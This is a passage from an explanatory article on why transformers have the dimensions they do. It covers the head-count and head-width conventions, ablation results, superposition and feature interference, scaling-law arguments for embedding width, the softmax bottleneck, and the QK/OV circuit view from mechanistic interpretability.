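# Why Transformers Are Built as They Are: Theory Behind the Design Choices and the Limits of Mechanistic Interpretability

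## The dimensions of a transformer and what would justify them

A transformer is a neural network for processing sequences such as text. It represents each token (a word or a piece of a word) as a vector of numbers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the vector at each position with information from other positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use some version of it.

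Developers choose a transformer's shape before training it. They set the length of the vectors, the number of layers, the number of separate attention computations in each layer and the width of each computation. Training then sets the weights but cannot change the shape. Most of these dimensions came from trial or habit, and theorists have since looked for better reasons for them. Meanwhile, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations that a trained network performs, have studied finished models to find out what the parts do. Both groups use the same basic vocabulary, which is easiest to learn by following one token through the model.

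### One token through one layer

Suppose the model has processed the sentence "The trophy did not fit in the case because it was too large" up to and including "it", and has to predict the next token. The sizes below are those of the 2017 base model.

The model first looks up "it" in a table with one row per vocabulary entry and gets a vector of 512 numbers. This length is the embedding dimension, $d_{\text{model}}$ or just $d$. "Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al., 2017) adds a second vector that encodes the token's position; many current models instead rotate some of the vectors inside attention by an angle that depends on position. The vector for "it" is now the initial value of the residual stream at that position. Each token position has its own running vector, which every layer reads and adds to. The original model rescales this vector after each addition. Newer models usually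 rescale only the copy that each component receives, so the stream itself remains a plain sum.

Attention comes next. The layer has $h = 8$ attention heads, and each head has its own query, key, value and output matrices. Head $i$ multiplies the stream vector at "it", $x_t$, by a 512 × 64 matrix $W_i^Q$ to get a query. It also multiplies the vector $x_s$ at "it" and at every earlier position by $W_i^K$ to get a key and by $W_i^V$ to get a value. Queries, keys and values all have 64 numbers here. This is the head width, $d_k$. The dot product of a query and a key, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to keep it in a range where training works, is a score. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that they become positive weights $\alpha_{ts}$ that add up to 1:

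$$\alpha_{ts} = \frac{\exp\left(x_t W_i^Q (W_i^K)^\top x_s^\top / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{s' \le t} \exp\left(x_t W_i^Q (W_i^K)^\top x_{s'}^\top / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, x_s W_i^V .$$

If "trophy" gets a weight of 0.9, then most of what this head delivers to "it" comes from "trophy".

The query and key matrices affect the attention weights only through their product, $W_i^Q (W_i^K)^\top$. Each matrix is 512 × 64, so the product is a 512 × 512 matrix with rank at most 64. The head can therefore compare two tokens along at most 64 independent directions out of 512. Papers on this limit often call the head width the rank and write it $r$.

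The layer then joins the eight head outputs end to end, which gives 512 numbers again, multiplies them by an output matrix $W^O$, and adds the result to the stream. The feed-forward layer comes next and works on each position separately. It expands the vector to $d_{\text{ff}} = 2048$ numbers, sets the negative ones to zero, projects back down to 512, and adds the result to the stream.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at "it" into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. Vaswani and colleagues reused the embedding table's weights for this matrix. Their translation model also had an encoder that read the source sentence. Most language models keep only the decoder, the half that generates text.

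### Eight heads for the price of one

Each head's query, key and value matrices have 512 × 64 = 32,768 parameters apiece, and its share of the output matrix has another 32,768. That makes 131,072 per head and 1,048,576 for eight heads. A single head of width 512 would have four 512 × 512 matrices, which also total 1,048,576 parameters. An attention layer has $4\,h\,d_k\,d_{\text{model}}$ parameters, so every choice that follows the standard convention $h \times d_k = d_{\text{model}}$ has $4d_{\text{model}}^2$. Computing the scores also takes the same number of multiplications, since eight dot products of length 64 take as many as one of length 512.

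"Attention Is All You Need" defends its use of several attention heads in only a few sentences. It reports that projecting the queries, keys and values several times was "beneficial", and that the total computation stays close to that of one full-width head. It also says that several heads let the model attend to "information from different representation subspaces at different positions", whereas with one head "averaging inhibits this". Averaging is a real reason to use more than one head, because each head produces only one set of weights per token. If "it" needs something from "trophy" and something else from "fit", a single head has to blend the two. But this doesn't justify choosing eight heads, 64 dimensions per head, or a product of exactly 512.

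"Attention Is All You Need" supports its choice of dimensions with an experiment. It trains variants of the base model on English-to-German translation and scores them by perplexity (how badly the model predicts the next word piece; lower is better) and BLEU (overlap with human reference translations; higher is better).

| Variant | Perplexity | BLEU | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 8 heads of 64, 6 layers, $d$ = 512 | 4.92 | 25.8 | 65 |
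| 1 head of 512 | 5.29 | 24.9 | 65 |
| 4 heads of 128 | 5.00 | 25.5 | 65 |
| 16 heads of 32 | 4.91 | 25.8 | 65 |
| 32 heads of 16 | 5.01 | 25.4 | 65 |
| 8 heads, keys cut to 32 | 5.01 | 25.4 | 60 |
| 8 heads, keys cut to 16 | 5.16 | 25.1 | 58 |
| 2 layers | 6.11 | 23.7 | 36 |
| 4 layers | 5.19 | 25.3 | 50 |
| 8 layers | 4.88 | 25.5 | 80 |
| $d$ = 256, heads of 32 | 5.75 | 24.5 | 28 |
| $d$ = 1024, heads of 128 | 4.66 | 26.0 | 168 |
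| $d_{\text{ff}}$ = 1024 | 5.12 | 25.4 | 53 |
| $d_{\text{ff}}$ = 4096 | 4.75 | 26.2 | 90 |

One head is clearly worse than eight, but models with four to sixteen heads perform about the same. BLEU is a coarse measure of these differences. The eight-layer model has better perplexity than the base model but scores 0.3 BLEU lower, the same gap as between four heads and eight. "Attention Is All You Need" reports one score per variant and no error bars.

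In the rows with narrower keys, eight heads with 32-wide keys lose 0.4 BLEU, but sixteen heads of width 32 lose nothing. So at this size narrow heads seem harmless as long as there are more of them, which would mean the total $h \times d_k$ matters more than the width of any one head. A handful of training runs is weak evidence for that, though. Vaswani and colleagues concluded instead that judging how well a query matches a key is hard and might need something more sophisticated than a dot product.

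The table includes no test of the standard split. The equal-compute variants all keep $h \times d_k$ at 512, and the narrow-key variants go below it. No variant goes above it, for example with sixteen heads of width 64. The embedding rows also don't isolate the effect of the embedding dimension, because the head width changes along with it.

The experiment was also tiny by today's standards. The training set had about 4.5 million sentence pairs, and the base model trained for 100,000 steps, or 12 hours on eight GPUs. At roughly 50,000 tokens per step, it processed about 5 billion tokens, counting repeats. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a family of models trained on 36 trillion tokens. The largest has 235 billion parameters, about 3,600 times as many as the 2017 base model.

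### How the split became a default

Models continued to follow the convention that the number of heads times their width equals the embedding dimension, even after the conditions under which it was tested had changed. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) tabulates the settings of well-known transformers from 2017 to 2024. GPT-3 has an embedding dimension of 12,288 and 96 heads of width 128. LLaMA has an embedding dimension of 8,192 and 64 heads of width 128. Gopher, Chinchilla and OLMo follow the same rule. The exceptions are two Google models, LaMDA, which has twice the standard number of heads, and PaLM, which has two thirds of it.

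Most of these models have heads of 64 to 128 dimensions, whatever their size. The embedding dimension grew sixteenfold from the 2017 base model to LLaMA, while the head width only doubled. The fraction of available directions along which a single head can compare tokens therefore fell from one eighth to one sixty-fourth. Amsel and colleagues know of no reason in principle, and no experiment, that favours this scaling over any other.

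They attribute the convention's survival to PyTorch and xFormers, two widely used software libraries that hard-code it. A PyTorch user who asks for more heads automatically gets narrower ones. In the talk slides *Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna describe rerunning the code of an earlier published experiment with only the head count changed. Adding heads made the model worse, while the parameter count stayed the same.

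In grouped-query attention, which *GQA* (2023) introduced and many recent models use, several query heads share one key head and one value head. This saves memory, because a model generating text has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens. It also brings the attention parameter count below $4d^2$, since the key and value matrices are smaller. The standard split then applies only to the query heads.

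*Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), a paper on how models store facts from their context, lists the dimensions of 20 open-weight models. Fourteen keep the standard split exactly, including Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-2-7B, and five depart from it, four of them from the Qwen3 family. The remaining model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, compresses its keys and values and doesn't fit the scheme. Other departures appear in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a model that runs on personal devices.

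| Model | $d_{\text{model}}$ | Query heads × width | Product | Product ÷ $d_{\text{model}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 16 × 128 | 2,048 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 32 × 128 | 4,096 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | 32 × 128 | 4,096 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 64 × 128 | 8,192 | 1.6 |
| gpt-oss, both sizes | 2,880 | 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 40 × 128 | 5,120 | 1.0 |
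| Mistral-Small-24B | 5,120 | 32 × 128 | 4,096 | 0.8 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 6,656 | 32 × 128 | 4,096 | 0.6 |

Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B have the same embedding dimension and head width, but the 14B model has 40 query heads and the 32B model has 64. The Qwen Team's description of the architecture lists these counts without explaining them. In every model in the table where the number of query heads times the head width differs from the embedding dimension, that product is a power of two, even when the embedding dimension is not (2,880, for example). Powers of two divide evenly among chips, so convenience may be the only reason, but that is a guess.

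The departures can be much larger. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the product of head count and head width in that model is so large that projecting it straight back to the residual stream would take too much computation, and the developers split the projection into groups to reduce it. The head width of 128 has persisted more than the rule that this product equals the embedding dimension, but it is changing too. The Qwen3.5 models in *ArchSpace* (2026), a study of architecture research, have heads of width 256 in the one layer out of four that uses full attention. Researchers studying something else still use the old rule. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) varies the embedding dimension from 512 to 3,072 with head width fixed at 128, so the head count rises from 4 to 24.

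### What would count as a reason

A number such as $d_k = 64$ could have five quite different kinds of justification.

Expressivity is what a model of a given shape can compute for some setting of its weights, whether or not training finds that setting. The remark about averaging is an informal argument about expressivity, since no choice of weights lets one softmax produce two separate attention patterns at once. Capacity is how many items or relations a component of fixed size can store and reliably recover. Questions about capacity therefore include a parameter budget, such as whether one wide head or many narrow ones can store more with 1,048,576 attention parameters.

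A shape can be expressive and still train badly. Trainability is whether gradient-based training, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce error, reaches good weights stably and with a reasonable amount of compute. It is a justification for dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ and for QK-Norm, a rescaling of queries and keys that the Qwen Team added to keep training stable.

A transformer's dimensions can be chosen to suit hardware, without reference to language. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) states that DeepSeek-V3's head count suited the balance of computing speed and memory bandwidth on one Nvidia chip, the H800, and is "inappropriate for other hardware". The team widened its model's heads from 192 to 256 dimensions and cut their number by a third. Parameters and training computation stayed constant, and benchmark scores held up.

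Vaswani and colleagues tuned their model empirically, by training several versions and keeping the best, and this is still common. Boya, Bandaru and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension*, propose setting the head count to roughly the number of independent directions in which token vectors vary. In a four-layer model, 10 heads matched 32 to within one percentage point on two text-classification tasks, with 69% fewer attention parameters. They call this evidence narrow and say they have no formal link between head count and the number of directions, so the proposed reason for using 10 heads remains untested.

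A size is sufficient for a task if a model of that size can perform it with some setting of the weights. It is necessary if no smaller model of the same kind can perform the task with any weights. Amsel and colleagues prove one result of each sort for the task of returning whichever of several points is closest to a query point. One head as wide as the embedding is sufficient, while a single layer of much narrower heads needs a very large number of them. A proof of necessity like this one applies only to the task and the class of models in the theorem. Extending it to language models would require showing that language contains such tasks and that extra layers can't get around the limit.

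Neither kind of theorem shows that a shape is the best for a given amount of compute. A sufficient size may be wasteful, and a model of the minimum necessary size may be very hard to train. Showing that a shape is best requires comparing it with others that use the same compute, and the answer depends on whether that means compute for training or for generating text. GLM-5 uses wider heads but a third fewer of them, which keeps training compute the same. During text generation, each head computes a dot product of 576 numbers regardless of its training width, so having fewer heads reduces the work per token.

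## Embedding dimension: how much a vector can hold

Of these numbers, the embedding dimension adds the most parameters when raised. Doubling $d$ quadruples both the standard $4d^2$ attention parameters in each layer and the $8d^2$ parameters of a feed-forward layer with $d_{\text{ff}} = 4d$. With a fixed number of parameters, a wider model must therefore have fewer layers, as *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) points out. But it has a longer vector at each position. After a few layers, the vector at "it" in the trophy sentence may have to hold the word itself, its grammatical role, what it refers to and a guess at the next word. Most of the theory about $d$ concerns capacity, meaning how many such properties fit in one vector and how clearly later layers can read them.

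### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. If feature $i$ has direction $w_i$ and strength $x_i$, the stream vector is the sum of all the $x_i w_i$, and a later component reads feature $i$ by taking a dot product with $w_i$. This reading is exact when the directions are perpendicular. But a space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ perpendicular directions, and the vocabulary alone has tens of thousands of tokens.

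Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a small network can get past this limit by using directions that overlap slightly, which they call superposition. Their network squeezes a list of $n$ feature strengths, $x$, into $d$ numbers and then tries to recover the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, $b$ is a learned offset, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance. The experimenters choose the features themselves instead of using language data, so they know exactly what the network should recover.

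The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The first feature has the direction $+1$ and the second has $-1$. If only the first is active, with strength 0.8, the network stores 0.8, reads out $(0.8, -0.8)$, and the ReLU turns this into the correct $(0.8, 0)$. If only the second is active, the network recovers it just as well. If both are active, with strengths 0.8 and 0.5, the network stores 0.3 and returns $(0.3, 0)$, which is wrong for both features. This kind of error is called interference. If each feature is independently active 1% of the time, sharing the dimension causes an error on one input in 10,000, whereas dropping the second feature causes an error on one in 100. Sharing is better for rare features and worse for common ones.

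Without the ReLU, the $-0.8$ would count as an error whenever the first feature was active, and a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent 20 features of decreasing importance in five dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, the networks kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks began to represent more than five, first by placing them in opposite pairs like the one above. Other networks, which had more features to fit in, arranged them in triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. The switch from dropping a feature to overlapping it with others was abrupt. In the two-feature case, a direct calculation of the loss confirms that the best arrangement changes suddenly at a particular combination of rarity and importance.

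They also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{w}_i \cdot w_j)^2},$$

where $\hat{w}_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature in an opposite pair gets 1/2 and a feature in a pentagon gets 2/5. These fractions can never add up to more than $d$, according to Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field. So a larger $d$ buys a larger total for the features to divide among themselves.

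Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat polygons are partly a quirk of their toy model. They also proposed that superposition explains why some neurons are polysemantic, though researchers disagree about how common such neurons are in language models.

### How much directions overlap

In hundreds of dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so features don't need a special arrangement. The squared components of a unit vector along $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1. If the vector is random, each squared component averages $1/d$, because no axis is favored. One of the axes can point along any other unit vector, so the average squared overlap between two random unit vectors is also $1/d$. The typical overlap is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.044 at $d = 512$ and 0.011 at $d = 8{,}192$.

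Arranging the vectors carefully barely improves on this. The mean squared overlap of $n$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions is at least $(n-d)/(d(n-1))$ (the Welch bound, 1974). For 50,000 vectors in 512 dimensions, this minimum is only about 1% below the value for random vectors.

One small overlap is harmless, but a component that reads one feature picks up interference from every other active feature. If $k$ others are active with strength 1, their contributions add up like random steps, typically to a total of $\sqrt{k/d}$. The table gives this total for 50 active features, assuming random directions. The last column gives the share of inactive features that would wrongly read above 0.5, halfway between absent and present.

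| $d$ | Typical overlap | Typical interference, 50 features active | Inactive features reading above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.044 | 0.31 | 1 in 18 |
| 2,048 | 0.022 | 0.16 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | 0.08 | 1 in 13 billion |

With 50,000 features and $d = 512$, a threshold of 0.5 would produce more than 2,500 false positives. At $d = 8{,}192$, it would almost never produce one. Capacity for rare features therefore grows much faster than $d$.

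These are averages, and a guarantee for every possible combination of features requires a wider vector. Shi and colleagues report a theorem by Garg and colleagues on reading features with one fixed linear map. To keep every reading within a set error whenever at most $k$ features are active, the vector needs a width that grows nearly as $k^2$. A decoder that searches for the fewest features that explain the vector needs a width of only about $k \log(n/k)$. A transformer's components read the stream with linear maps, some followed by a nonlinearity, so neither formula applies exactly. Both widths depend far more on how many features are active at once than on how many exist.

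### The argument that loss falls as 1/d

Larger language models predict text better, and their loss (the average penalty for poor next-token predictions) falls roughly as a power of their size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used the geometry of overlaps to explain this. Their argument has five premises:

1. Language has far more features than a model has dimensions.
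2. The model represents all of these features and doesn't drop the rare ones. Liu and colleagues call this strong superposition.
3. The directions spread out about as evenly as geometry allows, so their mean squared overlap is close to $1/d$.
4. The loss from imperfect representation is proportional to the squared overlaps. For squared error this follows almost directly. For cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, Liu and colleagues expand the formula in powers of the overlap and find that the squared term is the lowest one that depends on $d$.
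5. Imperfect representation accounts for enough of the total loss to set the trend as models grow.

It follows that this part of the loss is proportional to $1/d$, so doubling the embedding dimension halves it.

They tested the argument on a version of the 2022 toy model with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing the weight decay, a training term that normally shrinks weights. Ordinary weight decay made the network drop most features. Negative weight decay, which pushes every feature's vector towards length 1, made it keep them all. With all features kept, the loss fell as $1/d^a$, with $a = 1.01 \pm 0.05$, $1.0 \pm 0.1$ and $0.89 \pm 0.05$ for three very different distributions of feature frequency. With most features dropped, the loss matched the total frequency of the missing features, and it followed a power law only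 if the frequencies did.

If the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ above about 1.5, the loss falls faster than $1/d$, roughly as $1/d^{\,2(\alpha-1)}$. Liu and colleagues observed this rule in their experiments but couldn't derive it.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open-weight language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the output matrix as the feature's direction. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as $1/d$, and token frequencies had an $\alpha$ close to 1, for which the toy model predicts a loss exponent of 1. The measured loss fell with an exponent of $0.91 \pm 0.04$. For the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of $0.88 \pm 0.06$ from published fits. Both values are below 1 by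 about twice the stated uncertainty, which is close for such a simple theory.

### Other ways to get the same exponent

Shi and colleagues object that a matching exponent doesn't identify the mechanism. The measurements cover only the output matrix, using tokens as a proxy for features, and don't measure overlaps in the middle layers. The even spread of directions is also an assumption. Simulations of the toy model support it, but no one has proved it for a trained network.

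The objection seems stronger because other mechanisms could also produce an exponent near 1. In the toy model, a network that drops features has a loss exponent of about $\alpha - 1$, so features with $\alpha = 2$ would also give $1/d$. Token frequencies don't seem to follow $\alpha = 2$, but the frequencies of more abstract features could. Liu and colleagues also cite a theory in which many parts of a network do the same job with independent errors, and averaging their outputs gives the same $1/d$. They think this theory applies mainly to models with spare capacity.

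Depth is a further problem. In the model families they studied, wider models are usually deeper as well, so a curve fitted to $d$ alone also captures whatever the extra layers contribute. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, deal with this by fitting separate terms:

$$L = \frac{c_\tau}{\tau^{1/3}} + \frac{c_d}{d} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell} + L_0,$$

where $\tau$ measures training time, $\ell$ is the number of layers and $L_0$ is the unpredictability of the text itself. The formula fits Pythia and, with dataset size in place of training time, Chinchilla. Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance, although they report that fits with free exponents also work. They describe the width and depth evidence from Pythia as less conclusive than the evidence on training time, because the models cover a narrow range of sizes. They also acknowledge that most theorists trace the exponents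 to power laws in the data, which would make them vary from one kind of data to another.

The toy networks kept every feature because they were trained with negative weight decay. Liu and colleagues infer from the output matrix that language models are in strong superposition without it, but don't know why.

Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change. One test could train models that differ in width but not in depth, measure the overlaps inside them, and use these to predict the loss of a wider model before training it. A sharper test would keep $d$ fixed and change the overlaps. Interference would be a cause if the loss changed by the predicted amount, but if the loss depended only on $d$, something else about wide models would be responsible.

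### The softmax bottleneck

The embedding dimension also limits what the model can express in its last step, where the output matrix scores all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. Improving the rest of the model doesn't remove this limit.

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) shows how the embedding dimension $d$ limits the distributions a model can represent. It starts from a table of true log-probabilities, with one row per context and one column per token. The model's table of scores is the product of a matrix with $d$ columns and a matrix with $d$ rows, so its rank is at most $d$. The softmax ignores any constant added to a whole row, so the model can match a table of log-probabilities with rank up to $d + 1$. If the true table has a higher rank, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context. The paper hypothesizes that natural language has such a high rank, but the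 theorem doesn't depend on that hypothesis.

In a model with $d = 1$, each token and each context has one number, and a token's score is the product of the two. Every context then ranks the tokens in the same order or in reverse, so a token in the middle of the order can never be the most likely one.

Adding a second dimension removes this problem. If the tokens are placed around a circle, a context vector that points at a token gives it the highest score. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that with $d \ge 2$ a model can always rank the right token first and match its probability to any accuracy, whatever the size of the vocabulary. But this expressivity result guarantees little. With 50,000 tokens on the circle, the context vector must be more than a billion units long to score a token 10 points above its neighbours. The theorem also covers only the top token, while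 the bottleneck concerns the whole distribution.

*Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) describes an experiment that froze trained models of several sizes and fitted new output matrices of limited rank to them. Predictions became noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of the model's size. The 2017 base model has 512 dimensions, which is below that level, and Qwen3-0.6B has 1,024, which is right around it. Most of the larger models in use have several thousand dimensions, so the limit on expressivity probably affects them little. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) likewise summarizes the research as showing a partial limit in practice.

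Godey and Artzi argue that the greater harm occurs during training. The error signal at the output has $V$ numbers, one per token in the vocabulary, and the output matrix compresses it to $d$ numbers before it reaches the other layers. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models, they found that the part of the signal lost in this step has 95 to 99% of the original signal's length. The lost and surviving parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the surviving part has 14 to 31% of the original length, which still leaves the earlier layers with a poor copy of the error.

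To see whether this matters, they trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters, all with the same 4,096-wide body but with output matrices ranging in rank from 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the rank-32 model reached after 11 billion. Even between ranks 2,048 and 4,096, the average benchmark score differed by 0.55 points. In another experiment, a 576-wide model was trained on a language in which every sequence repeats a single token. Some setting of the weights solves this task almost perfectly, but with the largest vocabularies, training did not reach it at any learning rate they tried.

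So at current widths, the bottleneck seems mainly to make models harder to train. But the main experiment was short, and the gap in learning speed after 11 billion tokens may shrink over trillions. The experiment also narrowed only the output matrix and left the residual stream at full width, so its results could support changing the output layer as much as increasing $d$.

### Storing features and computing with them

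A model also has to compute new features from old ones, for example "a French word inside an English sentence" from two simpler properties. Computing features takes far more resources than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit that quantifies the difference for a simple task, computing $N$ logical ANDs of pairs of features when only a few features are active.

A vector of width $d$ can store a number of features exponential in $d$, because the width needed to store $N$ features grows only as $\log N$. Computation has a tighter limit. If one network design must be able to produce any $N$ chosen ANDs in any order, depending on its weights, then $N$ can't exceed roughly $d^2/\log d$. There are at least $N!$ orders, and telling them apart takes about $N \log N$ bits, but a network with a fixed number of $d \times d$ layers and a fixed number of bits per weight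 has only about $d^2$ bits. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit.

The bound is for a design that can compute any list of ANDs, and a network built for one particular list may need less. Hänni and colleagues found a way to compute the ANDs of all pairs at once. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and set its offset so that it fires only when at least two of them are active. The average output of the neurons connected to both features in a pair gives their AND. If each feature has its own dimension at the input, the number of neurons grows only as the eighth power of $\log n$. But for a million features $(\log_2 n)^8$ is about 25 billion, so the construction has no practical use at that size.

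It is less clear whether training finds such solutions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and it did better than a network that handles 50 perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features together in the target, and that the advantage vanished without this mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the mixing and found that a network trained with squared error handled only half the features. When they used the fourth power of the error instead, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network spread each feature over five to seven neurons and handled all of them.

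The counting argument does not by itself favor a larger $d$, because the number of parameters limits computation, and extra layers or wider feed-forward layers also add parameters. Outside the residual stream, interference also limits the relations that attention heads can store and appears in the weights between features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider interference in these weights a central obstacle to understanding circuits beyond single examples.

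### From a trend to a number

The nearest thing to a predicted width comes from Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*. They returned to the toy model, made all features equally important and asked when it pays to represent every one of them. Dropping a feature costs the same at any width. Representing it adds interference, which grows with the average number of active features, $E$, and shrinks with $d$. The two costs balance at a critical width of

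$$d^* \sim E \log \frac{n}{E},$$

up to a constant factor. Below $d^*$ the network drops some features, even when all are equally common, and extra width lowers the loss only slowly. Above $d^*$ it keeps them all and the loss falls as $1/d$. Strong superposition, which the 2025 argument takes for granted, is therefore something that a model has to be wide enough to reach. In trained networks with 10,000 features, the transition followed this formula over a range of values of $E$. It came at larger widths when some features were much more common than others.

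Guo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sarkar and Deka in which small models were trained to imitate a larger language model. When the small models' width was below a threshold of the same form, their loss stopped falling at a certain level.

Applying the formula to a language model requires $n$ and $E$ for natural language, and nobody has reliable values for either. If the constant factor is 1 and there are a million features, of which 100 are active at a time, the critical width is about 920. With 100 million features it rises only to about 1,400, but with a million features and 1,000 active it is about 6,900. The result depends mostly on $E$, and plausible guesses for $E$ give critical widths across the whole range in use. Guo and colleagues suggest instead estimating the statistics of language from the behaviour of trained models.

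Even an exact value of $d^*$ would only set a minimum embedding dimension. Loss keeps falling above it, so the best dimension depends on how much the same parameters would reduce loss elsewhere in the model. Liu and Gore can calculate a best ratio of width to depth, but only from coefficients fitted to existing models, and a wide range of ratios does nearly as well. The theory gives a reason to expect steady, diminishing returns from a larger embedding dimension, but not to choose 8,192 over 6,000 or 10,000.

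## What splitting attention into heads does

Every head in multi-head attention reads the whole stream vector. In the 2017 base model, that vector has 512 numbers. Typical code multiplies it by one 512 × 512 query matrix and then cuts the result into eight queries of 64 numbers, one per head. Each number in a query is therefore a learned weighted sum of all 512 numbers in the stream. Because the code includes this cut, people often mistakenly say that multi-head attention slices the embedding itself, with head 1 getting numbers 1 to 64 of each vector, head 2 getting numbers 65 to 128, and so on.

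### Joining the outputs is the same as adding them

The heads don't write in slices either. The layer joins their outputs end to end and multiplies by $W^O$, which looks like a step that mixes the heads together. In fact it only adds them up. Take a tiny model with a four-number stream and two heads of width 2, whose outputs at some position are $(1, 2)$ and $(3, -1)$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2 & 3 & -1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2&0\\0&1&0&1\\0&1&1&0\\1&0&0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&5&5&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

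The first head's numbers only ever multiply the top two rows, and the second head's only the bottom two. Call these blocks $W_1^O$ and $W_2^O$ and do the two products separately:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix}W_1^O = \begin{pmatrix}1&2&2&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}3&-1\end{pmatrix}W_2^O = \begin{pmatrix}-1&3&3&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

They add up to $(0, 5, 5, 0)$ again. The same holds for any number of heads, because multiplying a joined vector by a stack of blocks gives the same result as multiplying each piece by its own block and adding the products. Each head in this example changed all four numbers in the stream.

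*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) used this identity to treat the heads in a layer as independent components, each adding its own vector to the stream. Programmers prefer the joined form because one large matrix multiplication runs faster than several small ones.

### The QK and OV circuits

Once each head has its own output matrix, its whole computation fits in two formulas. Head $i$ scores token $s$ from position $t$, and then adds a vector to the stream at $t$:

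$$\text{score}_i(t,s) = \frac{x_t\, W_i^{QK} x_s^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \text{output}_i(t) = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha^{(i)}_{ts}\, x_s W_i^{OV},$$

$$\text{where}\quad W_i^{QK} = W_i^Q (W_i^K)^\top, \qquad W_i^{OV} = W_i^V W_i^O .$$

The second formula follows from moving $W_i^O$ inside the sum, which works because the attention weights are scalars. Queries, keys and values no longer appear in the formulas, since they are only an efficient way to compute the two products. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it copies and writes. With the attention weights fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the stream.

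The base model's limit of rank 64 on the QK product applies to the OV product too, since values also have only 64 numbers. At least 448 of the 512 independent directions in a source token's vector therefore never reach the destination through that head. (Rotary position encoding inserts a rotation in the middle of the QK product, and the rank limit still holds.)

Because the two circuits are separate, a single head can't learn some pairs of phrases without also favouring wrong combinations of them. Suppose a one-layer model has to learn that "keep … in" leads to "mind" and "keep … at" leads to "bay". A head can attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", but it then writes the vector for "keep" times $W^{OV}$, which points the same way whichever word is attending. So if the head makes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely, it must also favour "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage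 and colleagues found many such errors in the weights of trained one-layer models. Two heads can avoid the problem if one attends to "keep" only from "in" and writes "mind", and the other attends only from "at" and writes "bay".

### Subspaces without fixed axes

The deeper reason why slices of the stream would mean nothing is that the whole stream can be rotated without changing the model's predictions. For any rotation matrix $R$, we can replace every stream vector $x$ by $xR$, multiply every matrix that reads the stream by $R^\top$ on the left, and multiply every matrix that writes to it by $R$ on the right. The rotations cancel wherever a component reads the stream, since $xRR^\top W = xW$. The learned factors in the rescaling step before each layer belong to particular coordinates, so they have to be absorbed into the neighbouring matrices first. After that, nothing in the architecture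 distinguishes the stream's 17th coordinate from any other direction.

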